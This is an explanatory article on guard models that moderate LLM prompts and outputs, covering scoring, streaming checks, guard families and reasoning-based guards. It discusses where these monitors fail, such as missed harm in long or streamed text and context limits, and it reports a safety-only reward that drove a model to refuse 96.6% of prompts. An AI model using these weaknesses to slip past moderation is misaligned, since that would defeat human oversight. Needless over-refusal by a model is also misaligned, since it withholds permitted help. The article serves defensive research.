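# Guard models for LLM output moderation, and their limits on long, reasoning-heavy responses

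## What a guard model does and how it is scored

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that reads the text going into or out of a large language model and decides whether that text breaks a safety policy. Companies place guards around chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents to block content such as weapon instructions, leaked personal data and encouragement of self-harm. The guard returns a label, usually safe or unsafe, and often the category of harm. The generating model is the language model whose output the guard checks.

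An operator can put a guard on the prompt, the response, or both. Guarding the prompt saves money because a blocked prompt never reaches the generating model. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, lists this as an advantage. Guarding the response catches harm that the prompt gave no sign of. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. Guards on the response generally read the prompt too, because an answer such as "about two grams" means nothing without its question. Deployed systems often check both. For example, Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes a filter that runs the prompt and the model's output through a set of classifiers.

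Training the generating model to refuse changes its weights but adds no extra step when a request comes in. A guard leaves the generating model unchanged, so an operator can use the same guard with several models or replace it when the policy changes, but running it takes extra computing time on every response.

A guard's verdicts can also be used to train another model. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team at Alibaba used them as the reward for further training of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When the reward depended on safety alone, the model's refusal rate in non-reasoning mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. A second reward, which also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals, brought the rate down to 5.3%. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, still rated 98.1% of those responses safe, while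 a large Qwen model acting as judge rated 86.5% safe.

According to *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers first built guards by adapting encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which convert a passage into numbers for a classifier but don't generate text. Companies also offered moderation as a web service, including the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation API and Azure Content Safety. Inan and colleagues gave four reasons these tools suited chatbots poorly: none separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in a model's answer, each enforced one fixed policy, customers could not fine-tune them, and the underlying models were small. In December 2023 their team at Meta released Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter language model that takes the policy as part of its input. Most open guards since then have also been fine-tuned language models, trained on far more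 data. Meta's team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, while *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 87,000 training examples for WildGuard (2024), 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard (2025) and 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard (2026).

### Safety policies

Inan and colleagues divide a safety policy into a taxonomy, which lists the categories of risk, and guidelines, which define what counts as a violation within each category. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains a typical policy. Its categories are violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and jailbreaks (prompts that try to override a model's safety rules). The jailbreak category applies only to prompts. Whether content violates the policy often depends on the guidelines. Political content is not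 a violation in itself, for instance, but deliberately spreading demonstrable falsehoods about a government's actions is.

The same policy has three severity levels. Unsafe content is harmful in most settings, safe content is harmless in most settings, and the harmfulness of controversial content depends on the context or application. Operators can run such a guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. Strict mode would presumably suit a homework helper for children, and loose mode a tool for crime novelists. A guard's score therefore depends on the policy used to label the test data, and datasets built on different policies can label the same kind of text differently.

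### Tokens, streaming and reasoning traces

A language model generates a response one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. The model chooses each token based on the prompt and everything it has generated so far. Most chat products stream the response, displaying the text while the model is still generating the rest. The part of a response generated so far is called a prefix. A response of 160 tokens has 160 prefixes, the last of which is the complete response.

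Before the final answer, reasoning models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which the model breaks a problem down, tries approaches and corrects itself. According to *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026), such traces run to thousands of tokens. A guard has to cover everything its product displays, which in some products includes the trace.

The trace and the answer can also differ in safety. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks how to get mace past airport security, and the model describes ways to conceal the can in its trace, then refuses in its final answer. To build their benchmark, they ran 1,993 prompts through four reasoning models, two of which had been edited to suppress refusals, and kept 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer. Three large language models voted on the labels, and human experts re-annotated the items for which the models gave no verifiable evidence.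 In total, 46% of traces and 45% of answers were unsafe, but an unsafe trace did not always lead to an unsafe answer.

The onset of a response is the first point at which its content becomes unsafe. People agree poorly on the exact token, so when the Qwen team built a test of how quickly a guard reacts, it asked human annotators for the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence. It discarded the samples on which annotators were still inconsistent, which left 813 plain responses and 569 that included a reasoning trace.

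### Precision, recall and false alarms

Four numbers describe most guard experiments. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe. Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe items that the guard flags. F1 combines the first two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

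Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a guard needs both to be high to score well. But F1 ignores the safe items that a guard correctly lets through, which is a problem when most traffic is safe.

Suppose two hypothetical guards screen a benchmark of 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses. Guard A flags sparingly and Guard B flags freely. Both then screen 10,000 live responses, of which 100 are unsafe.

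| | Guard A, benchmark | Guard B, benchmark | Guard A, live | Guard B, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged | 375 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 75 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Safe responses flagged | 10 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 198 of 9,900 | 2,970 of 9,900 |
| Unsafe recall | 75% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| Precision | 97.4% | 76.0% | 27.5% | 3.1% |
| F1 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 40.2 | 6.0 |

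The guards look interchangeable on the benchmark, but on live traffic Guard B catches 20 more unsafe responses and blocks 2,772 more safe ones, roughly 139 for each extra catch. Precision and F1 change with the share of unsafe responses, while recall and the false positive rate do not. An F1 score from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a guard will behave where harm is rare, as it probably is in most products. In ToxicChat, a dataset of real prompts to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of the test prompts are toxic, whereas 46% of the traces in TRACE are unsafe.

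Two guard models can have similar F1 scores but make different kinds of errors. On the reasoning traces in TRACE, Meta's Llama Guard 2 has an F1 score of 63.67 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 has 63.08. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 errs mostly by flagging safe text and Llama Guard 3 mostly by missing unsafe text. An operator comparing only their F1 scores would miss this difference.

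Recall alone also misleads, because a filter that blocks everything catches every harmful request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit a guard deserves for the refusals around it, includes a guard that blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests. Unlike a filter that blocks everything, the guard had a block rate at least 85 percentage points lower on ordinary harmless requests, but the gap shrank to about 20 points on harmless requests chosen to be difficult. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers pick. The study also notes that the damage from a missed request depends on the generating model, which may refuse without the guard.

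Many guards output a probability that the text is unsafe, and the operator sets the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Which error is worse depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and a low false positive rate for consumer chat and creative tools.

### Judging at the end or during generation

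A response-level guard gives a single verdict on a complete response, so it can use all the evidence in the text. If the response is streamed, however, the user has had time to read it before the verdict arrives. A guard can instead judge prefixes of the response while the model is still writing, either after every token, as a token-level guard does, after every sentence, or at a fixed interval. The default interval in Amazon Bedrock is 50 characters, according to the AWS documentation page *StreamingConfigurations* (2026).

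A guard that checks a response as it is generated has less evidence for its early verdicts, and each additional verdict is another chance to raise a false alarm. For streaming, researchers therefore count a safe response as wrongly flagged if the guard flags it at any prefix. The complete response is the last prefix, so a guard that checks through to the end cannot have a lower false positive rate in streaming than on finished text, and its streaming rate can be much higher. Yu and colleagues compared WildGuard with their own SentGuard, which they trained to judge sentence by sentence. On complete responses, WildGuard averaged an F1 score of 88.3 over five benchmarks and SentGuard averaged 88.7. In streaming, WildGuard raised a false alarm on 23.76% of the safe responses in the BeaverTails dataset, compared with 7.92% for SentGuard. WildGuard's developers built it for finished responses,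 so its higher rate reflects use outside its design more than its general quality.

Judging a response early shrinks the exposure window, which is the unsafe text that the user has already read when the verdict arrives. Suppose a 160-token response streams at 40 tokens a second and the harm begins at token 60. A verdict at the end comes after four seconds, when 100 tokens have appeared since the harm began. A guard that checked every 20 tokens and recognised the harm at token 80 would reduce that to about 20.

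An operator can hold text back until the guard has cleared it, which delays the response but keeps users from seeing unchecked text. Amazon offers this as a setting, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In synchronous mode, the system buffers and scans each piece of text before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, it releases text immediately and blocks whatever follows once the guard flags a problem, so users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes. Microsoft (2023) gave a similar warning about asynchronous filtering in its Azure OpenAI service and limited the feature to customers it had approved.

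Long responses with visible reasoning are harder to moderate. At 40 tokens a second, a 6,000-token output takes two and a half minutes, so a verdict at the end comes late, while frequent checks with a response-level guard mean reprocessing the growing text each time. Guards also miss more unsafe content as text gets longer. When Chen and colleagues used harmless filler to stretch text from 256 to 32,768 words, unsafe recall fell by about 50 points on average across 15 guard configurations, while recall on safe text barely changed. Reasoning traces are also harder to classify than polished answers because they are informal and loosely structured. The 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 75.75 on prompts, 70.53 on final answers and 66.31 on traces.

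## Guards that classify the finished response

A guard built from a fine-tuned language model generates its verdict as a short text only after reading everything it has to judge.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

Each check begins with a template, a fixed form into which the system copies the conversation. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard's template four parts:

1. The guidelines, a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of what each one allows and forbids.
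2. The type of classification, meaning whether to judge the user's messages or the chatbot's.
3. The conversation, which can run over several turns.
4. The output format. The first line must read "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict needs a second line listing the violated categories.

One model can judge both prompts and responses because only a few words of the template change. In the tiger example, the model should label the user's question "safe" and the chatbot's advice to rob a zoo "unsafe", under criminal planning.

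A language model needs training before it fills in this form reliably. When Inan and colleagues tried the task on Llama 2 before fine-tuning it, they got malformed output instead of labels. Fine-tuning shows the model thousands of completed templates and adjusts its weights to make the correct verdict more probable. Meta trained for only 500 steps, or about one pass through three quarters of the labelled data.

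A guard trained this way could memorise one policy and ignore the guidelines in the template. To discourage that, the team edited the training examples. In some it deleted categories that the text did not violate, and in others it deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". It also shuffled the category numbers. The model could then get the right answer only by checking the text against the list in the template.

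### From a label to a score

Before generating each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In Llama Guard's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability that the first output token is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card, the later version computes its score the same way. An operator who needs only the score can stop the guard after one token.

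Google's guard answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text breaks a given rule. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), its developers give an explicit formula for the score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token. The developer chooses T and α. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests, the formula reduces to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Suppose the guard gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. The score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Raising T to 2 would lower it to 0.63, and setting α to 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.70. Raising either setting makes the score less confident by moving it towards 0.5, but doesn't change which answer is more likely.

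ShieldGemma checks a response against one rule at a time, so enforcing six rules takes six runs. For an overall verdict, its developers took the highest score across the harm types. Llama Guard checks a response against the whole list of rules in one run, although an operator can get a separate score for one category by putting only that category in the template.

The operator then picks a threshold. Inan and colleagues compared guards by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and a perfect guard has an area of 1. On Meta's own test responses, Llama Guard reached 0.953, OpenAI's moderation API 0.769 and the Perspective API 0.699. Meta had written the policy behind that test, so Llama Guard had an advantage. The ShieldGemma developers also report "optimal F1", the F1 score at the most favourable threshold. An operator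 has to set the threshold before seeing the traffic, so will probably do somewhat worse.

AUPRC also measures how well Llama Guard adapts to an unfamiliar policy. On a dataset labelled under OpenAI's rules, it scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the template, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the template also included two to four examples per category. OpenAI's API, trained on data of the same kind, scored 0.856. Adding examples therefore improved Llama Guard's score more than switching to OpenAI's categories did.

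### How the families differ

The main open guards of this type share the mechanism and differ mostly in what they report and in who labelled their training data.

| Guard | Base model and size | Harm categories | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 14 | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Cut down from Llama 4 Scout, 12B | 14 | Same, for text and images |
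| ShieldGemma (Google) | Gemma 2, at 2B, 9B and 27B | 6, one per check | Yes or No |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Mistral, 7B | None in the output | Harmful request, refusal, harmful response |
| PolyGuard (academic team) | Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 7B, Ministral at 8B | Llama Guard 3's list | As WildGuard, with categories |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 23 | Safe or unsafe for prompt and response, with categories |
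| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | 8B | Whatever the operator writes | Yes or No |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (Alibaba) | Qwen3, at 0.6B, 4B and 8B | 8 for responses | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with category and refusal |

"B" stands for billions of parameters.

People labelled the early training sets. Meta used its own red team. Google generated about 120,000 synthetic examples with language models, added 14,000 from an Anthropic dataset, and chose 15,000 of them for labelling, favouring varied examples on which an untrained Gemma model was unsure. Three people rated each one, and 10,500 went into training. Later sets are up to a hundred times larger because language models did most of the labelling, so guards trained on them learn those models' judgement, including their mistakes.

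*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label much of its data. In a sample of 500 labels, GPT-4 agreed with human votes on 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals but only 82% of harmful-response labels. Human annotators also disagreed with one another more about response harm than about refusals. Response harm seems to be the hardest of the three to label, and output filters depend on that label.

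WildGuard labels refusals separately because harm labels miss some failures. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless. Training on all three tasks also improved the guard, which averaged an F1 of 82.4 on four public response benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a version trained only on response harm.

Rao and colleagues then tested WildGuard as a filter around Tulu 2, an open chatbot, using 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts written in the same style. Without a filter, 79.8% of the harmful prompts succeeded. Llama Guard 2 cut this to 53.1% and WildGuard to 2.4%. With WildGuard, refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. However, the team had written many of WildGuard's training prompts with the same jailbreak-generating method that produced the test prompts, so it would probably do less well against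 new kinds of attack.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends WildGuard's approach to 17 languages. Of its 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuard's data and most of the rest are real conversations. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the English originals, a larger Llama model settled disagreements, and the team copied the labels to the translations. On the team's own multilingual benchmark, the seven-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored 74.1 on response harm, compared with 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. The half-billion-parameter version, one sixteenth the size of Llama Guard 3, scored 66.8.

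NVIDIA's guard uses low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which describes several rival guards, NVIDIA generated the training data synthetically. The guard's template, as reproduced by Artificial Analysis, has 23 categories, including "Needs Caution", which few other policies have. IBM's guards cover the widest range of uses. Besides detecting harm, the models in *Granite Guardian* (2024) check whether an answer matches the documents retrieved to support it. They also accept new risk definitions, although IBM warns that operators must test these. IBM trained the 2024 models on English only.

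Several families have newer versions than their papers describe. The Artificial Analysis comparison includes Nemotron 3 Content Safety, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Granite Guardian 4.1. The last two can reason before giving a verdict. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard instead gives an initial verdict with its first token and explains it on request. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page lists Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, as the company's latest. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so the 2024 models are still its guards for text.

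The guards' licences differ in ways that matter to companies. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification with few conditions. Kumar and colleagues chose ODC-BY, an open licence that requires attribution. Llama Guard 3 and 4 use Meta's own licences. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask Meta for permission to use it. Anyone who distributes a model built from Llama must begin its name with "Llama", which is why NVIDIA's guard is called Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3.

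### How the Qwen team built Qwen3Guard-Gen

Qwen3Guard has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen is a generative classifier of the kind described above, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores a response token by token. Qwen's announcement of the models shows Gen classifying a refusal to explain bomb-making. The three-line output gives the safety level as safe, the category as none and the refusal as yes.

About 59% of Gen's 1.19 million training examples are responses and the rest are prompts. Chinese makes up 27% of the data and English 22%. To write prompts, the team gave language models a keyword for each topic. It also made matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat "how to make" as a warning sign.

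Unsafe responses were harder to get because models trained for safety seldom write them, so the team used base models, which lack that training. It also collected output from reasoning models, including QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, to include reasoning traces in the training data. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and their votes reached an F1 above 90 on a human-checked set.

The "controversial" label took an extra step, since neither people nor models had supplied many examples of it. The team exploited the fact that a guard's strictness depends on its training mix. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples made the guard more permissive, and some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. The procedure in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has four steps:

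1. Split the training data at random into halves, A and B.
2. Train two guards on A with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flags readily and the other flags reluctantly.
3. Run both guards on B. Where they agree, keep the shared label. Where they conflict, mark the text controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every example has a label from guards that did not train on it.

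The team's description of step 2 assigns the mix with extra safe examples to the strict guard, which contradicts the team's own experimental finding that extra safe examples make a guard more lenient. The method works with either assignment, as long as one guard is stricter than the other.

The policy defines a controversial text as one whose harmfulness depends on context. The procedure tests only whether a change in training mix moves the text across the guard's decision boundary. The two probably overlap a good deal, but a text could also get the label because it is badly written or unusual, and a text on which cultures differ could miss the label if both guards had learned the same side of the disagreement.

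After adding the controversial label, the team cleaned the data again by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. They split the data into two new halves, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one and used it to correct labels in the other. For the four-billion-parameter guard, this raised average F1 on responses by 0.50 points in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. The controversial label had produced much larger gains on some prompt datasets.

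Strict and loose mode let one guard fit datasets with different policies. On prompts from ToxicChat, a version trained without the controversial label scored 71.1. With the label, it scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode, because ToxicChat's annotators tolerated more than the guard did. On Aegis, which has a stricter policy, strict mode scored 90.9 and loose mode 75.3. The differences were much smaller for responses. An operator could get a similar effect by setting a probability threshold, but the extra label provides two settings that need no calibration.

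### Comparing scores on responses

The Qwen team compared its guards with earlier ones on seven sets of English responses. The table shows F1 on three of them and the average over all seven.

| Guard | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.6 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
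| PolyGuard 7B | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 74.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 8B | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 78.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose | 64.2 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

The Nemotron guard in the table is the predecessor of v3, which NVIDIA trained on *Aegis2.0* (2025), its own safety dataset.

Qwen3Guard's developers ran this comparison themselves and chose how to average the scores. Their published average of 83.9 for the eight-billion-parameter guard uses whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each dataset. An operator has to pick one mode without knowing the labels. For responses, the difference is small, since strict mode alone averages 83.6. For English prompts, the published average is 90.0, but strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, both below PolyGuard's 87.0.

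The Qwen team also built one of the seven sets itself, from the output of reasoning models. Without that set, WildGuard's average rises from 79.9 to 81.4, while Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B stays at 83.9 by the published method. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B's lead on these benchmarks is modest, and WildGuard still does best on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that look dangerous. Size mattered less than might be expected, as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen averaged 82.0, ahead of every older guard in the comparison, including one 45 times larger.

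Scores differ more between datasets than between most guards. Llama Guard 4 scores 88.9 on XSTest and 42.5 on SafeRLHF because the datasets differ in both labeling policy and difficulty. Rankings also change between tests. The 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had the best F1 of any guard on Google's own response test, 75.8 against 65.6 for WildGuard, but it trails WildGuard by 14 points in the Qwen comparison.

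A guard can score very differently on two tests from the same company, so an operator can't predict its performance from either score alone. In the Llama Guard 3 model card, Meta reports an F1 of 93.9 on English responses, with a false positive rate of 4%. In the *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 scores 61 on a different internal test, with recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%. Meta describes this as an 8-point gain over Llama Guard 3, which must therefore have scored about 53 on the second test. The two tests use different data, and the second weights each harm category equally, so rare and difficult categories count for more.

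The Artificial Analysis comparison doesn't test the Qwen team's results on responses, because it scored only prompts and left the response slot in each template empty.

### The cost of waiting for the whole text

All these guards are trained on complete responses, each with a single label. The label doesn't mark where the harm began, so the training doesn't teach the guard to recognise harm early. An operator can still run the guard on an unfinished response, but such text was rare in its training data, which helps explain WildGuard's many false alarms in streaming.

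Waiting for the finished response can waste much of the generating model's work. If the first unsafe sentence in the earlier example, a 6,000-token output at 40 tokens a second, comes at token 500, the model writes another 5,500 tokens before the guard runs, and the operator pays for them even though they will be thrown away. If the product streams its output, the user has more than two minutes to read the unsafe text. Holding everything back until the check avoids this, but then even a user with a harmless question waits two and a half minutes to see the first word of a response of that length.

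Filtering prompts avoids this waste, but it can block prompts that the model would have answered safely, because it runs before the model responds. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts with Llama Guard 4 reduced violations more than filtering responses did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

Long outputs can also exceed the length a guard is built to handle. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and Google trained ShieldGemma on up to 8,000. The page for NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists an input limit of 8,000 tokens. The template, the policy and the user's prompt all take up part of that length. A reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would not fit in NVIDIA's guard, so an operator would have to split it and have the guard judge each piece without the rest. Guards also miss more harm in long text that does fit.

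This matters little when no user is waiting. Qwen recommends Gen for labelling and filtering datasets and for supplying rewards in training, where the text already exists and a verdict can arrive a few minutes late without harm. It offers Stream for live products.

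## Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict

Some newer guards write a few sentences or paragraphs about whether a text breaks the policy before they give a label. Researchers call this a chain of thought, or chain. These reasoning guards write a chain even when they judge a two-line answer. They differ from guards that moderate reasoning traces, which read the generating model's reasoning and may output only a single word.

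### Training a guard to reason

For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from four public moderation datasets that had labels but no explanations. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, its response and the correct labels, and asked for step-by-step reasoning that ended in those labels. This produced about 127,500 examples averaging 3.6 steps each. Because GPT-4o already had the answers, the examples show how to justify a correct label, which is easier than finding one. The team then fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters to write the reasoning before the labels.

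The next stage concentrated on hard examples:

1. The guard judges each training example several times, with enough randomness that the outputs differ.
2. If some outputs reach the right label and others the wrong one, the example counts as hard.
3. The team pairs a right output with a wrong one and trains the guard to prefer the right one. The method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other.
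4. Examples that the guard usually gets wrong receive more weight, up to 1.2, and those it usually gets right receive less, down to 0.8.

Three extra models, each trained on a different part of the data, supplied more hard examples. The finished eight-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 81.2 on five response benchmarks. The best earlier open guard in the comparison, MD-Judge, scored 78.7, and Llama Guard 3, built on the same base model, scored 65.0. Preference training contributed little to this lead, raising the average F1 across prompts, responses and refusals from 83.3 to 84.0.

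In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) ran a more controlled test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data twice, once with labels alone and once with reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The label-only guard averaged 83.2 on standard safety benchmarks, and the reasoning guard averaged 84.1. They then looked for more efficient ways to get the same result.

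- **Fewer examples.** A guard trained on 5,000 examples with chains scored 84.2, as good as one trained on the full set. With 500 examples and 50 passes over them, the score was 82.8. The main results include no label-only guard trained on equally small sets, so they don't establish that chains are what made the small sets sufficient.
- **Shorter chains.** DeepSeek-R1's chains averaged about 300 tokens. The team had the model compress them to one sentence of about 15 tokens, and a guard trained on these also scored 84.1.
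- **Two modes.** The team trained one guard on a mixture, half with chains and half without, and a marker at the start of each input told it which kind of output to produce. It scored 84.6 with a chain and 84.7 without.

The dual-mode result suggests that reasoning chains can help in training even if the finished guard never writes one. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard with written reasoning but has it output only labels, and the resulting four-billion-parameter model beat several guards twice its size.

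### Policies supplied at run time

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight reasoning models, of roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, that classify text under whatever policy the developer supplies. Llama Guard also takes its policy as input, but it learned to classify from one company's categories, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to reason from the written rules. Developers can change the policy by editing a document, which takes hours instead of weeks according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of teen-safety policies in this written form, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

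The gpt-oss-safeguard models derive from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the tool by rewarding consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test that gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model labels the text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of items, the larger model on 46.3%, the smaller on 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning on 43.2%, and the larger model before its safety training on 32.5%.

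Alibaba's guard, described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives its verdict before any explanation, the reverse of the usual order. Its first token is a code for "safe" or for one of 28 risk categories, so the explanation cannot affect the label.

Operators can add, widen or narrow categories in the input. To train the guard to follow these changes, the team had a language model write rules that would keep or reverse a text's original label. The same text could be safe under one rule and unsafe under another, so the guard had to use the rule to classify it.

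### The case for a written chain

A written chain of reasoning gives a human reviewer something to check. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark's label and asked three annotators to relabel them with its explanation in view. On prompts, the corrected labels raised GuardReasoner's F1 from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3 gained less than a point. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the corrected labels are biased toward GuardReasoner because the annotators revisited only its apparent errors and read its explanations first.

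An explanation is also less useful if it has little to do with the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reviews studies in which models' rationales were written after the decision or only weakly connected to it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought can contain invented content, including policy language that appears in neither OpenAI's standard policies nor the policy the user supplied.

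Reasoning chains may help more on hard cases. Sreedhar and colleagues found the clearest gains on difficult sets such as XSTest, and GuardReasoner's largest reported gain on prompts came on ToxicChat, which includes adversarial prompts. Chains may also help with unfamiliar policies, where the guard can't rely on the categories it learned in training.

### Does the chain improve the verdict?

Dongbin Na challenged this case in two papers in the summer of 2026. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data with and without the reasoning chains. Averaged over prompts, responses and refusals, the model scored 81.35 with the chains and 81.42 without them, each a mean of three training runs. Na also trained LeanGuard, a label-only encoder with 395 million parameters, which scored 82.9. The released one-billion-parameter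 GuardReasoner scored 82.05 under the same scoring.

Liu and colleagues had run a similar comparison and found a large benefit. The table shows these comparisons. Their benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Base model | F1 without chain | F1 with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, all tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, all tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 83.3 |
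| Sreedhar and colleagues, prompts and responses | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, responses | Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Na, all tasks | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.4 | 81.4 |

At one billion parameters, Liu and colleagues' reasoning guard and Na's score almost the same, but Na's label-only guard scores nearly seven points higher than Liu and colleagues'. Oddly, Liu and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter label-only guard also did worse overall than their one-billion-parameter one. The larger guard was weak mostly on refusals, where it scored 56.6. On response harm it scored 79.8, against 80.0 for the guard trained with reasoning chains. GuardReasoner's large advantage therefore seems to come mostly from a weak baseline, and any benefit for judging responses is about a point.

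Na offers an argument for why the chain should add so little. Let X be the text, Y its true label and R the chain. The guard generates R from X, with some random sampling, and has no other access to Y. Once X is known, R therefore carries no further information about Y, that is, I(Y; R | X) = 0.

Na concedes that this is nearly true by definition and leaves open whether the chain makes the decision easier to compute. In long multiplication, for example, the two original numbers determine every intermediate line, yet most people need to write those lines down. Na measured in several ways whether the same is true of moderation.

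One was to generate the chain again and see whether the verdict changed. In the first paper it changed on 5.08% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested GuardReasoner-VL, a three-billion-parameter successor to GuardReasoner that also reads images. Generating five new chains per input changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. The correlation between chain length and correctness was -0.03.

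These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A guard could reach the same verdict each time because its reasoning reliably leads there, so stable verdicts would show that the chain has no effect only if the guard reached the same verdicts without it. The length correlation is also weak evidence, because a guard may write more about harder cases, which would hide any benefit from the extra text. Sreedhar and colleagues provide better evidence on length, because they limited chains to one sentence and found no loss on standard benchmarks.

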